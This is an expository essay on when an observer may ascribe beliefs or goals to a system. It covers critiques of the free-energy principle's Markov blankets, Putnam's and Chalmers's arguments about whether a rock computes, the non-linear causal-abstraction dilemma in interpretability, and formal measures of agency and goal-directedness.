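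Biehl and colleagues also give counterexamples to the *free energy lemma*, the claim that one can always find beliefs, labelled by the internal states, for which the internal and active states move down the slope of the free energy. The lemma can fail in linear systems with Gaussian noise, even when both blanket conditions hold. It becomes trivially true if the beliefs may also depend on the sensory and active states, because one can set each belief equal to the correct posterior.

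Even where the lemma holds, the original argument has another flaw. It starts from the claim that the gap between the ascribed belief and the correct posterior has zero slope with respect to the internal and active states, and concludes that the gap is at its minimum of zero. But if the slope is zero everywhere, the gap doesn't vary with those states and can be any size. In Biehl and colleagues' example, it can be arbitrarily large.

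Later versions of the principle avoid these objections by attaching the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket, instead of the actual one. For the stone, this means attaching it to the core's average temperature over the moments when the surface temperature is the same, and that average does label the correct posterior. Biehl and colleagues point out that the most likely internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the thing's interior. One could read the same belief off the stone's surface.

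They also find a problem in one set of assumptions from the 2019 version. Adding them to the condition on influence means that sensory states no longer act directly on internal states, and active states no longer act directly on external ones, so the four groups form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. In a linear chain, the average internal state depends only on the active states, and the average external state only on the sensory states. Two blanket states can then have the same average internal state but different average external states, so there is generally no synchronisation map.

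### How often the assumptions hold

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examine how often systems satisfy the principle's assumptions. They study noisy linear systems whose parts influence one another only weakly, because these are the simplest systems that can show the required behaviour and allow exact calculations. They consider the assumptions unlikely to hold in more complicated systems if they fail in these.

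To a first approximation, every such system with the right pattern of influences has a Markov blanket. At the next level of precision, most don't. What is left over between inside and outside is proportional to

(effect of sensory on external × effect of sensory on internal) + (effect of active on external × effect of active on internal).

With one variable in each group and all four effects equal to 0.1, the leftover correlation is only about 0.005, so weakly coupled systems have blankets to a good approximation. The leftover correlation grows with the square of the effects. It vanishes in special cases, such as when the two terms cancel. At this level of precision, it also vanishes when influence runs in a single circle, from external to sensory to internal to active and back, but it generally does not when the couplings are stronger.

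The principle also restricts *solenoidal flow*, the part of a system's motion that circulates among likely states instead of settling towards them. Aguilera and colleagues find that solenoidal coupling between the groups disappears only if the groups influence each other symmetrically. Living things and their surroundings usually influence each other asymmetrically, and living things depend on one-way exchanges of energy and matter. The stone, whose surface and core affect each other equally, meets the symmetry requirement much more easily than a cell does.

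The synchronisation map is the least demanding of the assumptions. Aguilera and colleagues find that it exists in many linear systems and doesn't depend on a Markov blanket. This corrects the claim, which Ramstead and colleagues repeat, that a blanket guarantees the map.

Their last objection concerns how free energy relates to behaviour. The theory relates free energy to the *average flow*, the rate at which a state changes on average for a given blanket state. This can be very different from the rate at which the most likely state changes, though proponents had treated the two as the same. The stone's core has an average rate of change of zero at every surface temperature (when the surface is at 2, for example, the rate is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0), yet its most likely temperature moves whenever the surface temperature does. In simulations with weak random couplings, Aguilera and colleagues found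 that a quantity following the average flow drifted away from the true one, because it ignored the fluctuations that had shaped the system's path.

A later test used a system that looks more like a population of organisms. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated two reacting chemicals that form spots, which grow, divide, compete and die. The internal state was the concentration in a spot's core, the external state was the concentration in a ring just outside, and the proposed blanket was the flow of the two chemicals across the boundary. In 96,315 observations of spots, the dependence between the internal and external states was 0.075 on an information scale where zero means independence. Conditioning on the flow would have brought this close to zero if the flow were a Markov blanket, but it raised the dependence to 0.130.

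Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, and once that difference is known, learning one concentration reveals the other. Conditioning on the concentration at the boundary instead lowered the dependence by only about a fifth. The test used simple summaries of each side, so it doesn't rule out that another division of the system would work. A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius did screen the inside from what lay beyond the band, but Pearson notes that any field with short-range interactions would do the same, so this is not evidence of inference.

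### Replies, and two separate charges

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) responded to Biehl and colleagues by discussing solenoidal coupling and the difference between exact and approximate inference. They hold that the interpretation as inference emerges "only in expectation", as when researchers average many responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues reply that the average flow can point away from a state the system actually moves towards.

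The paper by Aguilera and colleagues drew published comments in 2022, including one by Thomas Parr. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) acknowledge an ambiguity about the flow of the most likely state, but dispute how Aguilera and colleagues treat surprisal and free energy. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) addresses the rarity of blankets with the *sparse coupling conjecture*, which holds that any large enough system has at least a weak Markov blanket. This fits the finding that blankets hold approximately under weak coupling, but the size of the error must still be worked out case by case.

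The most far-reaching reply redefines the blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many of the objections apply to "static" blankets, and that flames and organisms looked like counterexamples because their boundaries move. A newer formulation describes whole paths, or histories, instead of momentary states, and does not assume a steady state.

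This fixes the problem with the thermometer. Given the complete history of its surface temperature, the core's history depends only on the core's own disturbances, so the air's history adds no information about it. A synchronisation map also exists, because the core's average history determines the surface's history, which determines the air's average history. The pendulum has a blanket too, because the full history of the pivot's movements captures all of the machinery's influence on the pendulum. Pearson tested momentary states, so his result doesn't count against this version.

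Critics of the free-energy principle make two objections that need separate answers. The first is that it ascribes beliefs to too many things, such as a stone. Proponents largely accept this as a consequence of a very general way of modelling things. The second is that its assumptions hold for too few systems, which is a mathematical claim about particular versions of the theory. Biehl and colleagues have shown that the original derivation fails. Aguilera and colleagues have shown that the exact conditions on momentary states are rare in the linear systems they studied, especially where influence is as asymmetric as it is in living things.

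The free-energy principle can be charged both with attributing beliefs too widely and with setting conditions that are too strict, because the systems that meet the conditions needn't be the ones that seem to have beliefs. The stone meets them and a cell probably doesn't. Defining blankets over histories instead of states makes the conditions easier to meet, but it also makes the attribution of beliefs even wider, since the thermometer and the pendulum then have blankets too. Singling out animals requires a further condition that excludes the pendulum for a better reason than that its state depends on how its pivot moved in the past.

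## Does a rock compute? Limits on the interpretation map

The stone that counted as an estimator of the weather resembles an earlier example in the philosophy of computing. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every program of a simple type. Many cognitive scientists held that to have a mind is to implement the right program. If both claims were true, rocks would have minds, and Putnam took this as a reason to reject the cognitive scientists' claim. John Searle argued in 1990 that any physical system can be seen as implementing any computation, so his wall, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor Wordstar.

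Both arguments rely on a map from physical states to program states. An interpretation map takes physical states to beliefs, so a condition that keeps a rock from counting as running every program might also keep observers from ascribing beliefs too easily.

### Putnam's construction

Putnam's programs are finite automata without inputs. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and a rule saying which state follows which. His example alternates between two states, A and B, and he claims that a rock implements it from 12:00 to 12:07. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in detail:

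1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it.
2. Cut the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s₁ be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
3. Define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and a physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
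4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, and the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

Putnam adds that being in each state causes the rock to enter the next. The same method works for any automaton. For example, if the automaton goes from A to B to C and then stays in C, the observer maps s₁ to A, s₂ to B and the other five sets to C.

### Chalmers's two conditions

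Chalmers doesn't rely on the obvious objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural physical state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support the objection.

He objects instead that Putnam's map covers only what the rock did in one run. Implementing the automaton means that *if* the rock were in a state mapped to A, it would move to a state mapped to B, however it had got there. Had the sun come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state mapped to neither A nor B. An automaton may also have states that a particular run never reaches. If its rule takes C to D, a system that implements it must be one that would go from C to D, but Putnam's map assigns no physical states to C or D.

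Chalmers then shows that the argument can be repaired by assuming only that the rock contains a *clock*, which reliably runs through a long sequence of states, and a *dial*, which stays at whatever setting someone gives it. With the dial at 1, the observer maps the clock states to the automaton's run from its starting state. With the dial at 2, the observer maps them to a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and so on until every state has a counterpart. All the required conditionals are now true, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state has only one successor and a wind-up toy could go through the same sequence.

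An automaton with inputs can go from one state to several others, depending on the input. A clock changes state in the same way whatever the input, so it can't implement such an automaton. But Chalmers shows that this can also be fixed by adding an *input memory*, which enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. The observer maps each stored sequence to the state the automaton would reach after those inputs. Any system with an input memory and a dial therefore implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. For example, an automaton that outputs zero at every step would, if given an input memory and a dial, implement one that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless.

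His other condition is that states must have parts. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, each state is a list of components, and the rule says how each component changes depending on the others. Every component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rule must hold for every combination of component states. A system could meet this condition by recording alone only if each region recorded the contents of all the regions at every step. With three regions, the records would triple in size each time, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. Chalmers concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex automaton of this type does so because its parts really interact in the required way. He applies the same reasoning to Searle's wall, arguing that if its states had been different, they almost certainly wouldn't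 have followed one another as Wordstar's would.

### What the reply leaves standing

Chalmers admits that his definition still includes the impossibly large recorders. He suggests excluding them by requiring either that a uniform causal mechanism underlie each transition or that the mapped states be causally relevant to what the system does, but he leaves the details open. The condition on regions may also be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same item between regions.

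A weaker result survives. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states from one run. Chalmers accepts that Putnam's map matches a trace, so he and Bishop disagree about whether a trace is enough. It isn't enough for someone who wants to know what a device is doing, because a trace doesn't show what the device would have done with another input.

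Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that even if every system implements every computation under some description, claims about what a system computes need not be trivial. Once the context settles which computational description we are using, whether the system implements a particular program is a substantive question. On a pocket calculator, for example, the markings on the keys and the display settle which physical states stand for which numbers, and a faulty calculator then fails to add. This is a good defence of particular claims, but it relies on something outside the system to settle the description.

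### The comparison with beliefs

The consistency equation of Virgo and colleagues already contains Chalmers's first condition:

| | Putnam's rock | Consistent interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| States that the map must cover | Those the rock passes through | Every state of the machine |
| Inputs that must lead to the right state | None, or only those that arrive | Every input, except subjectively impossible ones |
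| Basis for the transitions | What happened in those seven minutes | The machine's rule for changing state |
| Grouping of physical states | Any grouping | Any grouping |
| What the states must match | Any automaton, named in advance | A model that the observer may choose afterwards |

Suppose a rock lies beside the thermostat's noisy sensor, which reads "cold", "cold" and then "warm". The observer ascribes to the rock a model in which the room stays as it is with probability 0.8 and the sensor is right three times in four. For these readings, the observer can interpret the rock's four successive states as probabilities of 0.5, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.45 that the room is cold, in agreement with Bayes' rule at every step. But the equation must also hold for a first reading of "warm", which should lead to 0.25. A rock that contains a clock moves to the same second state after either reading, and the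 observer has already interpreted that state as 0.75, so the interpretation fails.

The exception for subjectively impossible inputs weakens this protection, because an observer can choose a model that rules out every input that didn't arrive.

The last row of the table shows a deeper difference. Putnam claimed that a rock implements *every* automaton, including a complicated one that someone else picked. The self-copy interpretation shows only that every deterministic machine has *some* interpretation, because the observer chooses the hidden world to fit the machine. This interpretation meets Chalmers's first condition because it accounts for every state and every input. It also meets his second, because if the machine has parts, its duplicate has the same parts, and each part of the machine can stand for its counterpart.

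Chalmers wouldn't find this troubling for computation. He accepts that every system implements some automata, and thinks the notion would risk being vacuous only if every system implemented all of them. The worry is more serious for beliefs because the definitions require only that an interpretation exist. A machine does implement its own transition table, and saying so is harmless, but it is misleading to say on the same grounds that the machine has beliefs.

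### The recorder that believes anything

Chalmers's input memory has a counterpart for beliefs that brings back the stronger kind of triviality. We can interpret a recorder whose state is the list of all inputs so far as a Bayesian reasoner with any model and any starting belief. Each list stands for the belief that an ideal reasoner with that model and starting belief would hold after those inputs. A new input adds one entry to the list, and the longer list stands for the updated belief by definition, so the consistency equation holds in every state and for every input.

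The ordinary thermostat couldn't carry graded beliefs about a room that tends to stay as it is, but a recorder attached to the same sensor can. Under other interpretations, the same recorder is estimating the bias of a coin or the chance of rain. Choosing the model before examining the machine protects against the self-copy but not against the recorder. A real recorder eventually runs out of tape, but the equation can fail only at that point.

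Adding a recorder can also turn a system that failed the definition of a POMDP solver into one that meets it. Hansen's three-state controller acted optimally in the marketing problem, but its states couldn't carry consistent beliefs about consumers. If someone attaches a recorder that doesn't affect the controller's actions, the combined system satisfies Biehl and Virgo's definition, because its actions were already optimal and its states now include the full history of purchases, which the observer can map to the correct beliefs. A test of internal states then adds nothing to a test of behaviour. Putnam similarly complained that his argument would collapse functionalism, which defines mental states by their functional organisation, into behaviourism.

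Chalmers's suggestion about causal relevance would exclude this combined system, because the tape makes no difference to the controller's actions, but it would still allow a device that looks up its next action from the tape.

Another remedy is to require the interpretation map to be simple. With the recorder, the observer does all the inference when working out which belief each list stands for, and this work grows with the length of the list. With the difference counter, one short formula turns the stored number into a belief, however many inputs the counter has received.

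"Simple" then needs a definition, and researchers who study neural networks often choose linearity. A linear map multiplies each stored number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, perhaps with a constant. Requiring linearity excludes the recorder in the thermostat example. Under Bayes' rule, the ascribed probability of a cold room should be 0.879 after three "cold" readings, 0.799 if only the first reading had been "warm", and 0.693 if only the second had been. Changing these readings one at a time lowers the probability by about 0.08 and 0.19, so a linear map would lower it by 0.27 if both changed. Bayes' rule lowers it by 0.33, to 0.552.

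But whether the raw recording passes the linearity test depends on how the observer writes the beliefs down. For the two coins, the log odds are log 3 times the surplus of +1 inputs, which is a linear function of the recorded inputs. Written as probabilities, the same beliefs go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9 as the surplus goes from 0 to 1 to 2, and no linear map produces these unequal steps.

### Unrestricted maps in neural networks

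Interpretability research faces the same problem when it asks which algorithm a trained neural network carries out. A network's *activations* are the numbers that its layers compute on the way from input to output. In *causal abstraction*, a popular approach, researchers look for a match between these activations and the variables of a simpler algorithm, and they test the match by intervening:

1. Pass the activations at one layer through an invertible function, the *alignment map*, and assign a block of the resulting numbers to a variable in the algorithm.
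2. Run the network on two inputs. Copy the block from the second run into the first, convert the numbers back into activations and let the network finish.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

The share of cases in which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. This test goes further than requiring a consistent interpretation, because it changes the states that supposedly represent something and checks the effect on behaviour. Researchers usually train the alignment map to maximise this accuracy, and most restrict the map to linear functions.

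Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, dropped this restriction, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't contain. They proved that *any* algorithm can then match *any* network, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some choice of activations would produce each possible output;
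- the network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network and the algorithm both solve the task.

The second assumption makes each layer an input memory in Chalmers's sense. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed from it. The third assumption then allows the algorithm's states to be mapped to activations that lead to the right answer. Sutter and colleagues compare their proof to an extreme form of overfitting. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

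Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that researchers can often match a network to an algorithm when the maps between them are non-linear. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the match between the trained network and two plausible algorithms became much worse at the third layer, which would suggest that the network represents the relevant variables earlier. With non-linear maps, the match was close to perfect at every layer, so this evidence about location disappeared. The non-linear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. A third algorithm, which merely copies the first vector, stayed at around 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

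The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence in which one person gives something to another, the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm determines the order in which the two names appear and then picks the right one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was 100% accurate even when the weights were random. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything about language, so it can't be carrying out an algorithm for understanding sentences, and the accuracy must have come from the map.

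Sutter and colleagues tracked the match during training for the largest model. A complex map gave an almost perfect match from the beginning, although the model only started to get the answers right at around step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This seems to favour linear maps, but the researchers say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

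They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers who have reason to think the features they care about are linear can use only linear maps. Others have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principled rule for doing so. Linear maps are not always the right choice, since other researchers have found strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

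The non-linear maps failed when the people in the test sentences had names that didn't occur in training, which suggests another remedy. Researchers can test a map on new data and reject it if it has memorised its examples. This wouldn't rule out the recorder, however, because the map from lists of inputs to beliefs is correct for every list, even though the inference happens in the map and not in the recorder.

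### Belief states in a trained transformer

A *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, predicts what comes next from the text it is given. That text is a record of its inputs, so some map from it to an ideal reasoner's beliefs always exists, whatever the network has learned. The interesting question is whether a simple map from the network's activations gives the same beliefs.

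*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports such a map. The researchers trained transformers to predict the symbols emitted by artificial processes with hidden states. Because they had built the processes, they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian filter would believe after any sequence of symbols. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that can arise form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

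The researchers then looked for this pattern in the *residual stream*, the list of activations that each layer of a transformer adds to. A linear projection of the final activations onto two dimensions closely resembled the predicted fractal. They also found that representing the pattern was associated with lower prediction error.

A linear map has too few adjustable numbers to produce such a match by itself. Suppose a network has 100 activations. A linear map from these to a point in the triangle has 2 × 101 = 202 adjustable numbers, which is normally enough to put 101 sequences exactly where the researcher wants them. But with three possible symbols there are 59,049 sequences of length ten, so nearly all the points would have to land in the right place without further adjustment.

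We should expect some of this from any network that predicts well. The ideal forecast for the next symbol is the average of the forecasts for each hidden state, weighted by the beliefs, so good forecasts carry information about beliefs. But a transformer uses a non-linear step to turn its final activations into probabilities, so the activations needn't contain the beliefs in linear form. Processes in which two histories have the same ideal next-symbol forecast but different beliefs give a sharper test, because distinguishing those histories only helps the network predict later symbols.

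This close match does not make the transformer a reasoner by the strict definition, which requires exact agreement with Bayes' rule. A good linear fit also doesn't show that the network uses these beliefs, and Sutter and colleagues describe how this led researchers to move from fitting such read-outs to intervening on networks. Still, the case for ascribing beliefs is much stronger for the transformer than for the recorder, because the observer didn't choose the hidden world to fit the network, and the linear map is too weak to have done the filtering.

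### Moving the complexity elsewhere

The comparison with an ideal filter is informative because the researchers fixed the model before they fitted the map. If the model is not fixed first, limiting the map achieves little. In the self-copy interpretation, for example, each state stands for certainty about a state with the same name. This is the simplest possible map, and it would meet a requirement that the map be linear, or even that it leave the stored numbers unchanged.

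Limiting the map can even favour the worse interpretation. Suppose a device counts button presses from 0 to 7 and then starts again, but stores the eight counts under the scrambled codes 5, 2, 6, 0, 7, 3, 1 and 4. An engineer would say that code 6 means two presses. Under this interpretation the model is simple, because each press adds one, but the map needs a table of eight entries to translate the codes. The observer could instead take the codes themselves as the hidden states. The map then needs no table, but the model needs one to specify that 5 leads to 2, 2 to 6 and so on. A rule that limits only the map's complexity therefore favours the second interpretation.

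Complexity can also be moved from the interpretation map into the goal, as in the self-copy POMDP, whose reward encodes the machine's whole behaviour. A limit on complexity therefore has to cover the model and the goal as well as the map.

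## Judging an interpretation by prediction and simplicity

A short interpretation can still be useless, so a limit on complexity doesn't settle which ascriptions are worth making. Dennett responded to the triviality problem by asking what the observer gains from an interpretation. In *True Believers*, he treats the lectern in a lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that, and Dennett had picked the belief and desire to fit. He rejects the description because it adds no predictive power.

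Attributing beliefs and desires to people does make their behavior easier to predict. In the same essay, a woman on the phone learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears this can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to track an enormous number of particles.

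In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if the data can be compressed, meaning that some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list. The shorter description may get some items wrong, and observers decide for themselves how many errors to accept in return for brevity. Two people can therefore see different patterns in the same behaviour without either being mistaken.

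### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. A *device* description is a rule that gives the next output from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* description gives a goal and an environment, and predicts that the system will mostly choose the best actions for that goal. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola, so the device description is better. The go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. Described as a device, this network is a huge list of numbers, but its goal is just to win. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the borderline, because its rule and its goal are about equally short.

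The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a set of devices and give each a prior weight. The weighted average of the probabilities they give to the observed outputs is D.
2. Do the same for a set of agents to get A.
3. Start from even odds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

They tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, and a rule assigns a move to each, so there are 4^24, or about 3 × 10^14, possible rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, knows the map, and takes a best move but occasionally errs, at an unknown rate.

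For each description, the table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the description assigns to the moves. Lower is better, and a value lower by 1 means the description assigns the moves about 2.7 times the probability.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 200 million to 1 for a device |
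| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | at least 30 million to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

(For the wall-follower, the two costs imply odds of about 100 billion to 1. The probability that Orseau and colleagues print corresponds to about 30 million to 1.)

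The roundabout trip to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's behavior because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. For the random walk, the odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device description did better than the agent description. Treating each move as the roll of a fair four-sided die would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better (lower) than the score of either description.

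### Which agents to admit

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If every agent keeps a single goal, the agent description is 92.14 nats long and the device description 64.49, so the odds are about a trillion to 1 for a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents that sometimes change their goal. This shortened the agent description of the same moves to 30.30 nats, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent.

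McGregor and colleagues see their specification theorem as a challenge to this method, since an observer can find a goal to fit any deterministic behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* points out that the 2018 method assumes the observer already has well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

The grid shows how much this matters. Suppose the triangle turns right at every step for 24 steps in open space, meeting four situations six times each. The device mixture has to learn the response to each situation separately, so it gives the six identical responses in one situation a probability of 1/84, and all 24 moves a probability of about 1 in 50 million. Now let the observer admit one extra goal for each of the 4^24 rules, which is to follow that rule, and give these goals equal weight. One in 256 of the rules prescribes a right turn in all four situations. Averaged over all error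 rates, each of the matching goals gives the 24 moves a probability of 1/25, so the agent mixture gives them a probability of 1 in 6,400. The odds that the triangle is an agent are then about 7,800 to 1, even though it only goes round in circles.

Part of that lead comes from a difference in how the two mixtures handle errors. An agent has one error rate for all situations, while a device has separate probabilities for each situation. If devices were also fixed rules with one error rate, and the copied rules were the only goals, A and D would always be equal, and the probability of an agent would stay at 0.5 whatever the triangle did.

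The best reply is that a goal that merely copies a rule takes about as many bits to describe as the rule itself. Picking one of four balloons takes 2 bits, but picking one of 4^24 rules takes 48. If the observer gives longer descriptions less weight, rephrasing a rule as a goal doesn't make the agent description any better. That description is clearly better only when some goal is much shorter than any rule that fits the behaviour equally well. The specification theorem guarantees that a goal exists but not that it is short. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept that any measure needs a way to exclude goals that merely overfit the behaviour, and they mention penalising complex goals or defining goals over variables that don't include the system's own actions.

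This reply works when the observer has fixed a short list of descriptions, as in the grid example. It is weaker if the list includes every computable rule and each extra bit of a rule's length halves its weight. Some of those rules contain a planning program, so describing a go player as a device takes at most the length of that program more than describing it as an agent. The odds in favor of an agent therefore can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also reducing the weight of devices that need more computing time. But agents' planning time isn't counted, so almost everything may then look like an agent, and they propose reducing the weight of each goal to compensate. They describe the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. Understood that way, the method is sound, but it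 measures how well a system fits a chosen list of agents and devices.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Even an observer who is sure that a system has goals may not be able to identify them by choosing the simplest interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a program meant to learn what a person wants by watching them. Because people make systematic mistakes, the program has to infer both a *reward*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits if the planner produces the person's policy when given that reward.

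Without further assumptions, every reward fits, because a planner may ignore the reward altogether. Armstrong and Mindermann call some of the fitting pairs degenerate. Here are three for the thermostat:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and follow the thermostat's rule | 0 for everything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the thermostat does, 0 otherwise |
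| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the thermostat does, 0 otherwise |

The middle pair has the same reward as the self-copy POMDP.

One would expect Occam's razor to reject such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward. This takes very little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy itself.
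2. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few fixed lines of code, so it is not much longer than the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the shortest pairs that fit.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these small steps have short programs. It also doesn't establish the length of the intended pair, which is the one that matches human judgements about what the person wants and where they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this pair is much longer, which is plausible but unproven. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much irrelevant numbers change the price someone will pay for chocolate or wine. It also has to reflect human standards of rationality, which differ between cultures and can change when someone reorders the questions.

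A weaker conclusion doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. So even if the intended pair were the shortest, program length would hardly distinguish a person who competently seeks comfort from one who wants discomfort but consistently acts to avoid it.

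This result is compatible with the claim that a go program's goal is shorter than its list of weights. If a go program always plays the best move, the shortest code that computes its policy may be a search for winning moves. The degenerate reward for "doing what the program does" is then short too, but only because it contains that search. So the behaviour has a compact pattern, as Dennett's test requires, and the pattern involves winning. But the total length doesn't show whether winning belongs to the reward or to the planner.

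Changing the measure of complexity does not help much. If the measure includes running time, the planner that ignores its reward is still almost as simple as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. If the observer requires the two halves to be about equally complex, a combination that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest can still meet the requirement.

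Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observed behaviour can supply these. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes.

Looking inside the system can help. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two programs they write for her differ in whether she consults the cards or Bob's behaviour. But an observer can infer her goal from the program only by trusting that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, so the observer still faces the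 problem of choosing an interpretation map.

### Scoring the predictive gain

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, directly on Dennett's criterion. The observer picks a goal and asks how well it predicts the system's actions compared with guessing at random:

1. For each level of success that a policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
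2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts the system's actions.
3. The score is its average log probability for those actions, minus the average for random guessing.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives this a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, unless one adds a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. A lectern can do only one thing, so it scores 0 for every goal, in agreement with Dennett.

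The score depends heavily on which variables the goal may refer to. If a goal may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

The thermostat with a perfect sensor and a slow heater scores 0.69 per step if the goal concerns only its own outputs. If the goal instead gives one value to a warm room and another to a cold one, the long-run score is only about 0.015 per step, because a system that cared only about warmth would heat all the time. If the goal also subtracts 0.3 for the fuel used in each step of heating, the score returns to 0.69. Nearly all of that score comes from the observer's decision to include fuel in the goal.

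MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes pushes the system off course. When they made a good policy act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they widened the goal region from one square to four, the score for reaching that region fell, because more policies do well on an easier goal and success is weaker evidence that the system is trying to reach it. But the highest score for any goal they considered stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted it well.

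Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is general. For example, it is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. They also describe a grid with no cheese, where wandering about is as good as any other way of looking for it. That case seems less serious, because the measure gives a score of 0, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence. It is harder to handle two mice competing for the same cheese, because what one mouse should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

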